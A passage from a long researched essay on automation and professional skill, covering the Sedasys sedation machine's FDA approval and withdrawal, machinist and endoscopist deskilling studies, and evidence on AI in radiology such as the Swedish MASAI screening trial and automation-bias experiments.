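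Sedasys offered gastroenterologists another way to give the drug. The FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2013) describes how it worked. The medical team entered a dose rate, and the machine calculated a starting dose from the patient's weight, gave it over three minutes and continued with a steady infusion. It tracked breathing, blood oxygen, heart rate and blood pressure. It also regularly prompted the patient, by sound and vibration, to squeeze a handset. If the patient responded slowly or not at all, the machine limited how far the team could raise the dose. If blood oxygen fell to 92%, it paused the drug and resumed at a lower rate. If the patient stopped breathing or oxygen fell further, it stopped the drug until a clinician restarted it.

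### What the Sedasys trial compared

The main trial in 2007 randomly assigned 1,000 patients at eight sites to sedation with Sedasys or with the usual midazolam and opioid. Its main measure combined how far a patient's blood oxygen fell below 90% with how long it stayed there, so 20 seconds at 85% counted as roughly 100 units. Colonoscopy patients averaged 17.8 units with Sedasys and 98.8 with the usual drugs. In stomach examinations the averages were 38.6 and 60.2, a difference that could be due to chance. Colonoscopy patients sedated with Sedasys also recovered in an average of 2.7 minutes, compared with 6.3 for the others, and their doctors were more satisfied with the sedation.

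In the trial, 12 Sedasys patients went into deeper sedation than intended, compared with 5 in the other group. The FDA's *SEDASYS Computer-Assisted Personalized Sedation System* (2011) adds that five Sedasys patients and one in the other group briefly entered general anaesthesia. An outside panel had voted 8 to 2 in May 2009 to recommend approval with conditions, but the FDA refused in February 2010. It argued that the trial did not justify letting people without anaesthesia training give propofol, and that nobody had tested Ethicon's training programme in a study of patient outcomes. Ethicon answered that none of the five Sedasys patients who entered general anaesthesia had stopped breathing or had a drop in oxygen levels.

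The FDA also wanted Sedasys tested against trained anaesthesia staff giving propofol by hand, while Ethicon said the fair comparison was the midazolam that Sedasys would replace. Ethicon complained that the FDA had never mentioned anaesthesiologists in the control group before refusing, according to Becker's ASC's *Johnson & Johnson and FDA Clash Over Rejection of Sedative*. That complaint about procedure was reasonable, but the FDA was right about what the trial could show. Sedasys did better on blood oxygen than nurses giving midazolam, but nobody had shown that it matched an anaesthesiologist. The extra over-sedation with Sedasys, 12 cases against 5, might be due to chance, but it is still a concern because propofol has no antidote.

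The FDA scheduled an appeal hearing for December 2011, cancelled it, and approved Sedasys in May 2013 after further talks. The approval covered only light to moderate sedation of healthy or mildly ill adults during the two kinds of examination. One trained member of the team had to watch the patient and do nothing else, and an anaesthesia professional had to be on site, ready to help. Ethicon could get the on-site rule lifted by running two further studies, of 866 and 7,430 patients. The rule would stay if staff failed to answer even one alarm in the smaller study, or if anaesthesia staff had to make two rescues in the larger one.

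### The anaesthesiologists' objections

The American Society of Anesthesiologists had opposed approval at the 2009 hearing and welcomed the refusal. Becker's ASC's *ASA Responds to FDA's Rejection of Johnson & Johnson's Computer-Assisted Anesthesia Device* reports that the society's concerns included a lack of safety data and the limits of the machine's monitoring. Anaesthesiologists also had objections based on watching patients. The 2014 article *Robotic Anesthesia* points out that Sedasys could not adjust sedation for the discomfort that the next stage of an examination would cause. An anaesthesiologist who sees the doctor preparing to push the camera round a bend in the bowel can give more drug beforehand, whereas a machine that reads vital signs responds afterwards. The article is otherwise enthusiastic about automated anaesthesia, so this objection is hard to dismiss as self-protection.

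Goudra, Singh and Chandrasekhara (2014), in *SEDASYS®, airway, oxygenation, and ventilation*, warned that a successful examination often needs deep sedation, which Sedasys was not allowed to provide, and that the machine might even raise costs. Once the device was approved, the society changed its approach. It set up a committee to study the restrictions and planned to meet the company about supervision and training, according to *ASA Launches Response to FDA's Approval of SEDASYS Sedation System* (Becker's ASC). It later issued guidance for anaesthesiologists whose hospitals were introducing such machines. In Abbott's terms, it was moving from full control of propofol towards a settlement in which others gave the drug under its supervision.

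### Why hospitals did not buy Sedasys

Ethicon launched Sedasys in October 2014 and announced its withdrawal in March 2016. Its price should have given it a large advantage. *The Sinking of Sedasys* (2016), from AORN, the American association of operating-room nurses, puts the cost at $150 to $200 per case, compared with $600 to $2,000 for an anaesthesia professional.

But a clinic that bought Sedasys didn't get the saving. Insurers typically paid the clinic a fixed sum for a colonoscopy, which had to cover equipment, supplies and drugs. They paid a separate fee to an anaesthesiologist who gave propofol, so using one cost the clinic little. If the clinic used Sedasys instead, the insurer no longer paid that fee, and the clinic had to pay for the machine's disposable parts out of its fixed sum. The machine could cost up to $200,000.

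Loma Linda University Medical Center in California first used Sedasys for every colonoscopy patient who met the criteria. Because each case cost more and took longer to prepare, it later kept the machine only for patients whom the usual drugs sedated poorly. Its head of gastroenterology, Michael Volk, thought others might adopt Sedasys if Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, paid for anaesthesia separately. His view matters because Sedasys was meant to help gastroenterologists.

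Anaesthesia professionals gave other reasons. William Landess, a nurse anaesthetist and lawyer, suspected that clinics feared lawsuits, and added that some had wanted to use Sedasys with no anaesthesia provider at all, which the FDA didn't allow. Press reports encouraged that idea, such as Engadget's *J&J's anesthesia-bot loses against its human counterparts* (2016), which described a machine that let any nurse or doctor put a patient under. Two anaesthesiologists, Mahmoud and Mason, blamed the design in *Recent advances in intravenous anesthesia and anesthetics* (2018). Sedasys could lower the dose by itself but not raise it, its dosing schedule was too slow for short stomach examinations, and moderate sedation left patients and doctors dissatisfied. In the trial, however, doctors had rated Sedasys above the usual drugs. By 2016, doctors may have been comparing it with the deep sedation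 that an anaesthesiologist could provide.

Safety concerns may also have contributed to the withdrawal of Sedasys, though Ethicon denied this. The FDA classed a recall of the device that began in May 2015 as Class 1, its most serious category, according to *Recall of Device Recall SEDASYS*, a record in a database run by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ).

Professional opposition probably hurt Sedasys most before its launch. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Case study*, a US government summary of the failure, lists the society's opposition as a cause alongside the small number of procedures the approval covered. But the FDA had its own evidence of over-sedation, and its outside panel voted 10 to 0 to require someone whose only job was to watch the patient. The rule requiring anaesthesia staff on site was a small burden for large hospitals,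 which have them anyway, and a heavier one for independent clinics hoping to do without them. Virginia Mason Medical Center in Seattle used Sedasys in more than 8,000 procedures and found that it improved efficiency and patient satisfaction. Andrew Ross, who led gastroenterology there, said the company had told the hospital it was withdrawing Sedasys purely for economic reasons. Jeffrey Apfelbaum, a former president of the society who had chaired its review of the machine, was disappointed and said that if a future device improved safety and satisfaction, "it will be welcomed by the anesthesia community".

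## Deskilling among machinists and endoscopists

Sedasys was on sale for less than two years, too briefly to change anyone's skills. A machine that stays in use can deskill jobs and the people who do them, and can keep beginners from getting the practice that made their seniors good. A profession that has given up a task to a machine can still claim the right to supervise the machine, but that claim is weak if the supervisors could not do the work themselves.

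### Who writes the machine's instructions

Harry Braverman, a former coppersmith, argued in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974) that managers separate the planning of work from its execution. A craftsman does both. Managers study how the craftsman works, move the planning into an office, and give workers detailed instructions. Workers who only follow instructions need less training, cost less, and can't easily dispute how long a job ought to take. Braverman thought the pursuit of profit pushed employers to do this wherever they could, and that they chose machines that helped.

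*Social choice in machine design* (Noble, 1979) examines a choice about how to automate machine tools, such as lathes and milling machines, which cut metal into parts. Traditionally, a machinist guided the tool with cranks and levers and judged the cut by hand, ear and eye. In the 1940s engineers wanted to automate these tools without losing their ability to make small batches of many different parts. They could already build a machine that followed signals on a tape, but the hard part was getting the machinist's knowledge onto the tape.

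General Electric, Gisholt and a few smaller firms solved this in 1946 and 1947 with a system called record-playback. A machinist made the first part while a magnetic tape recorded the machine's movements, and playing the tape back made identical parts. Noble called this "a multiplier of skill", because the machinist still supplied the knowledge. If a machinist making 50 brackets knew to slow the cutter near a thin edge, the tape would record the slower cut and repeat it on the other 49.

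The alternative was numerical control. John Parsons, an Air Force subcontractor who made helicopter rotor blades, sold the idea to the Air Force in 1949, and engineers at MIT demonstrated a working machine three years later. A programmer turned the engineering drawing into a mathematical description of the tool's path, then into hundreds or thousands of coded instructions. Nobody had to cut a first part by hand. Few of the MIT engineers had machining experience, and they expected to reproduce a machinist's skill easily. They soon found that programming was the main obstacle to making the system economical.

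Numerical control won largely because the Air Force paid for it. The military spent at least $62 million on it between 1949 and 1959. Until 1953 only one toolmaker had invested its own money. In 1955 the Air Force committed to buying, installing and maintaining more than 100 of the machines in its contractors' factories, and other toolmakers then joined in. The Air Force also pushed a single programming language, APT, which could describe almost any shape but needed large computers and highly skilled programmers. Some aircraft companies already had simpler working languages of their own, but their senior managers imposed APT to keep the Air Force's business.

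Noble argued that the designers of numerical control also wanted to take skill, and control over it, off the shop floor. This motive is hard to separate from the military one. The Air Force needed wing panels and engine blades with difficult curves, and record-playback could only repeat a shape that a machinist had managed to cut. Even a buyer with no interest in weakening machinists would have had reason to prefer numerical control for those parts. An ordinary workshop making brackets had much less reason to prefer it, but got the same technology because the Air Force had created the market for it.

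### Whether machinists lost their skill

In the late 1960s the sociologist Earl Lundgren surveyed larger shops that used numerical control and found that planning had moved from the shop floor to the office, as Braverman's argument would predict. But Noble argued in his 1979 essay that the outcome in each factory depended on the relative strength of workers and managers, not just on the machine's design.

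Noble expanded the history into a book, *Forces of Production* (1984), which led to an exchange between Kuttner and Fallows in the *New York Review of Books*. B. Kuttner, the president of Computer Tool and Die Systems, accepted that aerospace firms had separated programming from cutting. But those firms had fewer than 10% of the numerically controlled machines in use. Most were in small job shops, where Kuttner thought they raised workers' skills. Kuttner was in the business, but his objection is about numbers and doesn't depend on his motives. The journalist James Fallows, who had reviewed the book, admired the history but thought Noble had overstated how far automation must deskill workers.

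Maryellen Kelley's surveys of American plants in the 1980s support part of Kuttner's case. In many plants, machine operators wrote at least some of the programs, and operators in small plants were the most likely to do so. Other sociologists doubted that Braverman's argument held for the economy as a whole. Paul Attewell objected in 1987 that case studies of declining crafts can't show what is happening to work in general, since new skilled jobs appear elsewhere. Kenneth Spenner's 1983 review found that studies of whole workforces mostly showed little change or a slight rise in job complexity. The evidence on how much freedom workers had was scarcer and less encouraging. On average, the evidence did not show general deskilling, although some groups of workers clearly lost skilled work.

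No licence reserved planning for machinists, so it passed to whoever wrote the program. In Abbott's terms, machinists kept treatment but lost diagnosis and inference. A machinist who wrote the programs had a good claim to run the machine, while one who only loaded metal and watched was easy to replace with a lower-paid worker. Licensed professions are better protected, since the law may require their members to approve the plan. But approval gives professionals little authority if they only sign plans made by someone else.

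### People who only watch the machine

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) considered what happens to people who keep their jobs when the work is automated. Her examples were chemical plants, power stations and aircraft that mostly ran themselves while a human operator stood by. Designers automate because they think operators are unreliable, but they leave operators the tasks they can't work out how to automate, the most important of which is taking over when something goes wrong.

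Physical skills deteriorate without use, particularly timing and a sense of how hard to adjust a control. An experienced operator changes a process smoothly, in few moves. After a long period of watching a computer run the process, the same person may overshoot and correct repeatedly, and then can't tell whether the plant is faulty or the correction was clumsy. Knowledge of how the process behaves also fades without use. Operators also need a sense of the plant's current state, and in manually run plants some came in 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get it. An operator who suddenly has to take over from a computer doesn't have that time. Takeovers also happen when conditions are abnormal, so they demand more skill than ordinary manual operation did.

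Experiments on attention had shown that even highly motivated people can't watch a display for more than about half an hour if little happens on it. An alarm can replace the watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. And if the computer decides faster than a person can, using more information, the person can't check each decision as it happens. Bainbridge concluded that the human monitor "has been given an impossible task."

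Bainbridge also noticed that operators whose job had shrunk to monitoring insisted on high pay, as the last sign of a status that the work no longer justified. At one plant, managers had to be present at night because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual. Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short time in every shift, or practise on simulators if that isn't possible. The most reliable systems might need the most training, because their operators would get the least practice on the job.

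Such forgetting also happens in office work. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a 2018 study in which Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues examined accountants who had relied on automated software, without AI, for more than ten years. When their firm took the software away, the accountants found they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

Losing a skill does no harm if nobody needs it again. In Tanner (2026), *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, the surgeon Nabil Chehade remembers worrying that young colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen to twenty years later, Chehade says, surgeons can handle many of those complications without opening the abdomen. But surgeons could not have known this in advance, and patients would have suffered if the instruments had improved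 more slowly.

### Colonoscopy in Poland before and after AI

During a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel and removes any adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Doctors differ in how many they find. The usual measure is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination. In a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials, it raised the detection rate by about 8 percentage points.

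*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined how doctors performed without AI after they had begun using it. Four Polish centres introduced AI software in late 2021 as part of a randomised trial, and it switched on automatically on some days and off on others. Budzyń and colleagues compared the examinations that doctors did without AI in the three months after the software arrived with those from the three months before. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after its arrival to give doctors time to get used to it.

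Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years of experience. Before the software arrived, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4%. Afterwards, on days without it, they found at least one in 145 of 648 patients, or 22.4%. The rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about 21% in relative terms. If the two groups of patients were alike, the doctors were missing adenomas in about one in five of the people in whom they would previously have found one.

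The fall did not show up on every measure. Doctors still found about 0.06 advanced adenomas per examination. These are the adenomas most likely to become cancer, but they are rare enough that the study could have missed a modest fall. On days with the software, doctors found an adenoma in 25.3% of patients, also below the rate before the software arrived, though this difference could be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues concluded that if using AI makes doctors worse when they work without it, the comparison group in the randomised trials will do badly and the software will look better than it is.

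### Objections and later studies

The study was observational, so something other than AI may have caused the fall. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, notes that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 before the software arrived to 1,382 afterwards, so doctors may have been tired or rushed. Budzyń and colleagues trace the rise mainly to the suspension of Poland's national screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and those patients may have differed from earlier ones. The second group had more men, which should raise the detection rate, and was slightly younger, which should lower it. Adjusting for sex and age left the result almost unchanged, but the age adjustment only separated patients under 60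 from older ones. The researchers also had no record of how long doctors spent looking, which would have helped show whether they were hurrying.

Rates fell the most at the centres where they started highest. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones. That might explain why rates fell further at some centres than at others, but it doesn't easily explain why they fell at all four.

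Osmani also doubted that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested that they had changed their habits instead. An earlier eye-tracking experiment by Troya and colleagues fits this explanation. Doctors moved their eyes less when the software was on, perhaps because they were waiting for it to mark something. In a letter, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) prefer the term "skill reallocation". When a tool reliably does part of a task, doctors practise that part less and pay more attention to others, such as exposing the whole bowel wall. They think this becomes unsafe only if a hospital doesn't preserve the skills that doctors need when the tool fails. They want hospitals to measure performance with and without AI separately, and to schedule periods of work with the AI switched off, much as Bainbridge proposed for plant operators. In their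 reply to the letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori wrote that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses and that trials should now test them.

The closest thing to a replication of the Polish study found no loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. The odds of finding a polyp after AI were 0.93 times those before (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish figure for adenomas was 0.69, so a loss that large looks unlikely in Norway.

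Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies measured different things. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so the effect may fade once the software is gone. Another possible explanation is that doctors used to AI overlook mainly small growths, which matter less. The Norwegian measure excluded polyps under 5 millimetres, and the Polish doctors found as many advanced adenomas as before.

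A Japanese study weighs against the idea that alternating between work with and without AI is the problem. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) analysed 4,712 colonoscopies over three years at one centre with AI in half its examination rooms. Detection without AI did not decline. Doctors who started with high rates kept improving, and the others stayed about the same. The 2025 editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls this reassuring but notes that the team included developers of the software. It also wrongly reports that the Polish fall in detection was concentrated among less experienced doctors, when all 19 were experienced.

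*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, a 2026 letter, points out that in the Japanese data, doctors working without AI found significantly more large adenomas, and found invasive cancers at more than twice the rate. It suggests that the software draws attention to trivial growths at the expense of dangerous ones. The study matched patients but did not randomise them, and cancers are often large enough to see without help, so the gap may partly reflect which patients were examined with AI. If the letter is right, though, doctors could keep their unaided skill and still do worse when using AI.

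The Polish finding that AI erodes doctors' skills therefore has little support from other studies. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of deskilling in clinicians only in that study. The result still weakens doctors' claim to supervise AI, because they kept their licences and responsibility throughout, and neither would have revealed the decline. The researchers noticed it only because the centres kept doing some examinations without AI. A hospital that used the software for every examination would have no such comparison and couldn't tell whether its doctors would catch what the software missed. The argument that deskilled doctors make poor supervisors of diagnostic AI depends on measurements that few hospitals have reason to make.

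### Beginners and the supply of experts

Bainbridge reported a concern that the first automated plants relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would lack those skills. Lovett (2026), in *The Tragedy of the Cognitive Commons*, applies a similar worry to whole professions. A law firm hires juniors to search documents and write first drafts. The juniors learn from this work, and some become experts who can spot subtle mistakes in other people's drafts. Nobody planned this as a training system, and if AI writes the drafts, the firm no longer has a reason to pay for it.

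An employer that stops hiring beginners keeps all the money it saves, but the resulting shortage of experienced workers would affect every employer, because they all recruit from the same pool. Lovett compares this to the overgrazing of common land. A firm that keeps training people may also lose them to a competitor that doesn't. The shortage would be slow to appear, since today's experts learned their trade years ago. Lovett estimates that if firms began cutting junior posts in 2023, it would show up between about 2030 and 2045.

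Lovett cites an analysis by Brynjolfsson and colleagues of an American company's payroll records, which cover over 25 million workers. In the occupations most exposed to AI, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by 16% between October 2022 and September 2025, relative to what would otherwise be expected. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the same occupations grew by more than 8%. In less exposed occupations, employment grew at similar rates across age groups. But Lovett also cites a Danish study that found no effect on workers' earnings or hours in the first two years of generative AI. None of these figures measures expertise, and Lovett presents the decline of whole professions as a prediction that has not yet come true.

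Beginners who get a job may also learn less in it. In a trial that Lenharo describes, researchers at the AI company Anthropic gave 52 software engineers a basic coding task and prompted half of them to use an AI assistant. On a quiz about the task afterwards, those with the assistant averaged 50% and the others 67%. The gap was especially wide on questions about finding errors in code, the skill needed to supervise AI-written code. One short exercise can't show how someone develops over years, but the Norwegian colonoscopy trial ran for longer. Its seven less experienced doctors found polyps in 31.9% of examinations before AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% after it was removed. When the researchers adjusted for differences between individual doctors, though, the odds of finding a polyp after removal were almost the same as at the start. The software raised the doctors' results while it was on,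 but Pedersen and colleagues could not show that they had learned anything lasting from it. Some of these doctors did very few examinations in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest gain or loss.

A shortage of beginners could strengthen the claim of those already in a profession for a time, because experienced people become scarcer and can truthfully say they know how to do the machine's work. Their successors may hold the same licence without knowing how to do that work. Lovett expects the problem to develop more slowly in medicine than in software or legal research, because medicine requires supervised practice whether or not an employer needs the labour. Professions without such a rule depend on employers continuing to find juniors useful.

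Lovett's argument assumes that AI will continue to need human checking in work where mistakes are serious. If AI became reliable enough not to need checking, a profession could lose its experts without harming its clients. The remaining problem would be what happens to the people who had expected to become experts.

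## Radiology, where the profession absorbed the machine

Lovett fears that professions will stop training beginners without anyone deciding to. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, recommended doing so deliberately in radiology, the medical specialty that interprets X-rays and other scans. "People should stop training radiologists now," Hinton told a conference in Toronto. In the longer version that Inside Story quotes, Hinton said it was obvious that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, then allowed that it might take ten.

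The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the room, separates Hinton's prediction from the advice that came with it. The prediction soon had some support. Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* describes CheXNet, a free program from 2017 that detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of qualified radiologists. The advice turned out badly. American radiologists train for five or six years, so those who started in 2016 qualified about when Hinton expected nobody to need them, but hospitals couldn't find enough radiologists. According to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed*, Hinton conceded in 2025 that he had looked too narrowly at image analysis and expected change too soon, but he still thought the general direction was right.

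Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*, reports that the number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10% in ten years. In May 2026 employers were advertising 7,469 radiology jobs, 1,470 of them open for more than 60 days. Average pay rose 9% in a year to reach $571,000 in 2025. Slashdot's *AI Isn't Replacing Radiologists*, a summary of Mousa's article, reports that training programmes offered a record 1,208 posts in 2025. Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete* notes that the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota has increased its radiology staff by 55%, to 400, since Hinton's remark.

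AI products multiplied over the same period. *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee and Youn, 2026) counted 1,430 devices that the FDA had authorised by the end of 2025, including 331 in that year. Radiology accounted for 77.5% of those authorised from 2023 to 2025. By September 2026 the FDA's list had 1,614 entries, according to IntuitionLabs.

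Lee and Youn warn that authorised products are not necessarily used, and only about half of American radiologists use any AI. Makers got 96% of these products authorised by showing that they were similar to something already on the market, which seldom requires a clinical trial. AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes* reports that researchers found registered trials for only 0.3% of the radiology tools. The evidence for AI is much better in breast screening than in the rest of radiology.

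### The Swedish screening trial

In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The MASAI trial tested whether software could decide which mammograms needed a second reader. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) report in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* that 105,934 women took part at four sites in southwest Sweden between April 2021 and December 2022. Once a woman's images were ready, the hospital's image archive randomly assigned her to standard double reading or to reading with AI. The women and the staff who took the images didn't know which group they were in, but the radiologists did.

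In the AI group, a program called Transpara scored each examination's risk from 1 to 10, set so that each score went to about a tenth of examinations. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. For scores of 8 and above, the program could also mark suspicious spots, but radiologists were supposed to finish reading the images before turning on the marks. They could see the risk score throughout. For the riskiest 1% of examinations, they had instructions to call the woman back for further tests unless the finding was obviously a false alarm.

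If nine-tenths of examinations need one reading and a tenth need two, the average is 1.1 readings per examination instead of 2, a 45% reduction, which is very close to the reduction in the trial.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women called back | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Called back but had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
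| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists did 44.2% fewer readings with AI and found 29% more cancers (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%), with almost no increase in false alarms. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier analysis of the first 80,033 women, which found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without it, a difference that could just barely have been due to chance.

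Finding more cancers isn't always good for patients, because some would never have caused harm. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive, and most of those were small and had not reached the lymph nodes. The other 23 were in situ, meaning they had not spread into surrounding tissue. The trial found no increase in the lowest-grade in situ cancers, the kind doctors worry most about treating needlessly.

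The trial's main purpose was to count interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings after a mammogram that seemed clear. A screening method that misses more cancers should produce more of these. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues decided in advance that AI-supported reading would pass if its interval cancer rate was less than 20% above the standard rate, allowing for chance. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026) reports a rate 12% lower than the standard one, with a confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. AI-supported reading therefore passed narrowly. The trial showed that it was acceptable on this measure, but did not show that it was better.

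The rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. If all 76 extra cancers found at screening would otherwise have been diagnosed within two years, the difference should have been much larger than 11. Many of the 76 would probably have been found at a later screening, or perhaps never. Results from later screening rounds should help show how many fall into each group.

Fourteen of the 16 radiologists had read screening mammograms for more than five years, and the trial used one AI product and one make of mammography machine. The trial also saved work only by cutting second readings. American clinics usually have one radiologist read each screening mammogram, so the Swedish method would save them no readings unless the software read some mammograms without a radiologist.

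ScienceBlog reports that some screening programmes in Sweden and Denmark already use AI, largely because they are short of radiologists. Germany's programme still requires two radiologists to read every mammogram. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* found that German radiologists detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it. The study was not randomised, so it is weaker evidence than the Swedish trial.

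### When the software is wrong

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested how radiologists respond when the software is wrong, whereas in MASAI it was mostly right. In the study, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. They saw ratings that supposedly came from an AI system but had been chosen by the researchers. The first ten were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust them, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

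When the suggested rating was correct, inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly, moderately experienced ones 81.3% and very experienced ones 82.3%. When it was wrong, those figures fell to 19.8%, 24.8% and 45.5%. Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists got most of these mammograms wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were also the most swayed by suggested ratings that were too high, which in practice would mean calling back more healthy women.

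As Diagnostic Imaging notes, Dratsch and colleagues had no comparison with radiologists working unaided, so they couldn't tell how many of these mistakes would have happened anyway. A clinic would probably soon stop using a tool that was wrong on 30% of cases. The experiment doesn't show how often AI misleads radiologists in practice, but it is good evidence that a specialist's check is much weaker than it is supposed to be.

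A later study, described in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, examined the more dangerous mistake, in which the software fails to flag a cancer. The share of cancers the typical radiologist caught fell from 71% to 39%. Eye tracking showed radiologists looked at these cancers less often and for less time, much as endoscopists' eyes moved less when polyp-marking software was on.

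In MASAI, about nine in ten women in the AI group had their mammograms read by only one radiologist, who could see that the AI's score was not in the top group. A radiologist who read less carefully after seeing a low score had no colleague to catch a mistake. The interval cancer results suggest that any such mistakes did not outweigh the software's benefits, at least among the trial's 16 radiologists.

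### Why AI predictions often fail to help

Radiologists also make the opposite mistake. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues gave radiologists chest X-rays to assess, sometimes with an AI prediction and sometimes with information the AI lacked, such as the patient's medical history. The history improved their assessments, but on average the AI predictions did not.

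Agarwal and colleagues trace this to two errors. The first is giving the AI too little weight, as the national security professionals did with forecasting advice in the experiment by Logg and colleagues. The second is treating the AI's opinion as independent of one's own. Suppose half of a certain group of patients have pneumonia. From one patient's X-ray, a radiologist puts the chance at 60%, which is odds of 1.5 to 1, and the AI puts it at 80%, or 4 to 1. If the two opinions rested on separate evidence, it would be right to multiply the odds:

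1.5 × 4 = 6, or 6 to 1, a chance of about 86%

But both opinions come from the same X-ray. If the AI's estimate already reflects everything the radiologist noticed, the right answer is still 80%, and a radiologist who arrives at 86% has counted the same evidence twice.

These errors are hard to reconcile with the deference that Dratsch and colleagues found. Pranav Rajpurkar, one of Agarwal's co-authors, says in Radiology Today that radiologists sometimes defer too much to AI and sometimes dismiss its valid findings. The set-ups may explain part of the difference. Dratsch's supposed AI had just been right ten times in a row. It also gave a finished rating that a radiologist could accept, whereas a radiologist given a probability still has to decide.

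Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless the errors can be corrected, it is usually best to send each case either to a radiologist or to the AI, and rarely to a radiologist with AI help. Rajpurkar and the cardiologist Eric Topol also argue for separate roles in RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*, though they don't favour complete automation either. Their proposal is awkward for the profession because radiologists have kept control of AI by treating it as an assistant, and these results suggest that it is often of little use as one. MASAI worked better, perhaps because its software was mainly used to decide how many radiologists should read each scan, and radiologists were told to form their own view before seeing its marks.

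### How radiologists decide to overrule it

Sarah Lebovitz and colleagues observed radiologists at a large American hospital who used AI tools to help diagnose breast cancer, look for lung cancer and estimate children's bone age. The tools' results often differed from the radiologists' judgments and came without explanations. Only the radiologists looking for lung cancer regularly used the results in their final decisions. They had worked out ways to question a result, such as rechecking the image for what might have produced it. In the other two departments, radiologists mostly set the results aside because they had no way to tell whether the tool or their own judgment was right, and little time to find out.

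*Implementing AI in Radiotherapy* (Baeza, Hindmarsh and colleagues, 2026) summarises another of Lebovitz's findings, that the tools used only the image, while radiologists also drew on the patient's history and other test results. This kind of information helped in Agarwal's experiment, though the radiologists there discounted the AI more than the information could justify.

Harry Scarbrough and colleagues interviewed British radiologists, service managers and health service leaders about AI. The radiologists saw it as an "antagonistic agent that interfered with their work roles and relationship with patients", one that restricted what they could do and challenged their jurisdiction. The leaders welcomed AI, and the managers hoped it would get patients through faster.

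Staff who plan radiotherapy reacted very differently. Before treating a tumour with radiation, they outline nearby organs that the beam should avoid, sometimes on as many as a hundred images per patient. AI can now draw these outlines. Baeza and colleagues interviewed 32 oncologists, scientists and radiographers at five English cancer centres that had used these tools for at least a year. The interviewees were overwhelmingly positive, and one oncologist said, "We cannot do without AI". Patients weren't necessarily treated sooner, because the centres were treating more of them.

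Baeza and colleagues explain this with Abbott's point that professions benefit from passing on "dangerously routine work". The staff gave up the tedious drawing but still corrected the outlines, and the oncologist still approved them. Experience may also have mattered, since people often fear a tool less once they have used it. But the task itself probably matters more. Oncologists who no longer draw outlines still choose the treatment. Other doctors rely on many radiologists mainly to diagnose from images, and the AI in radiology departments is designed to do that.

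### Normal scans without a radiologist

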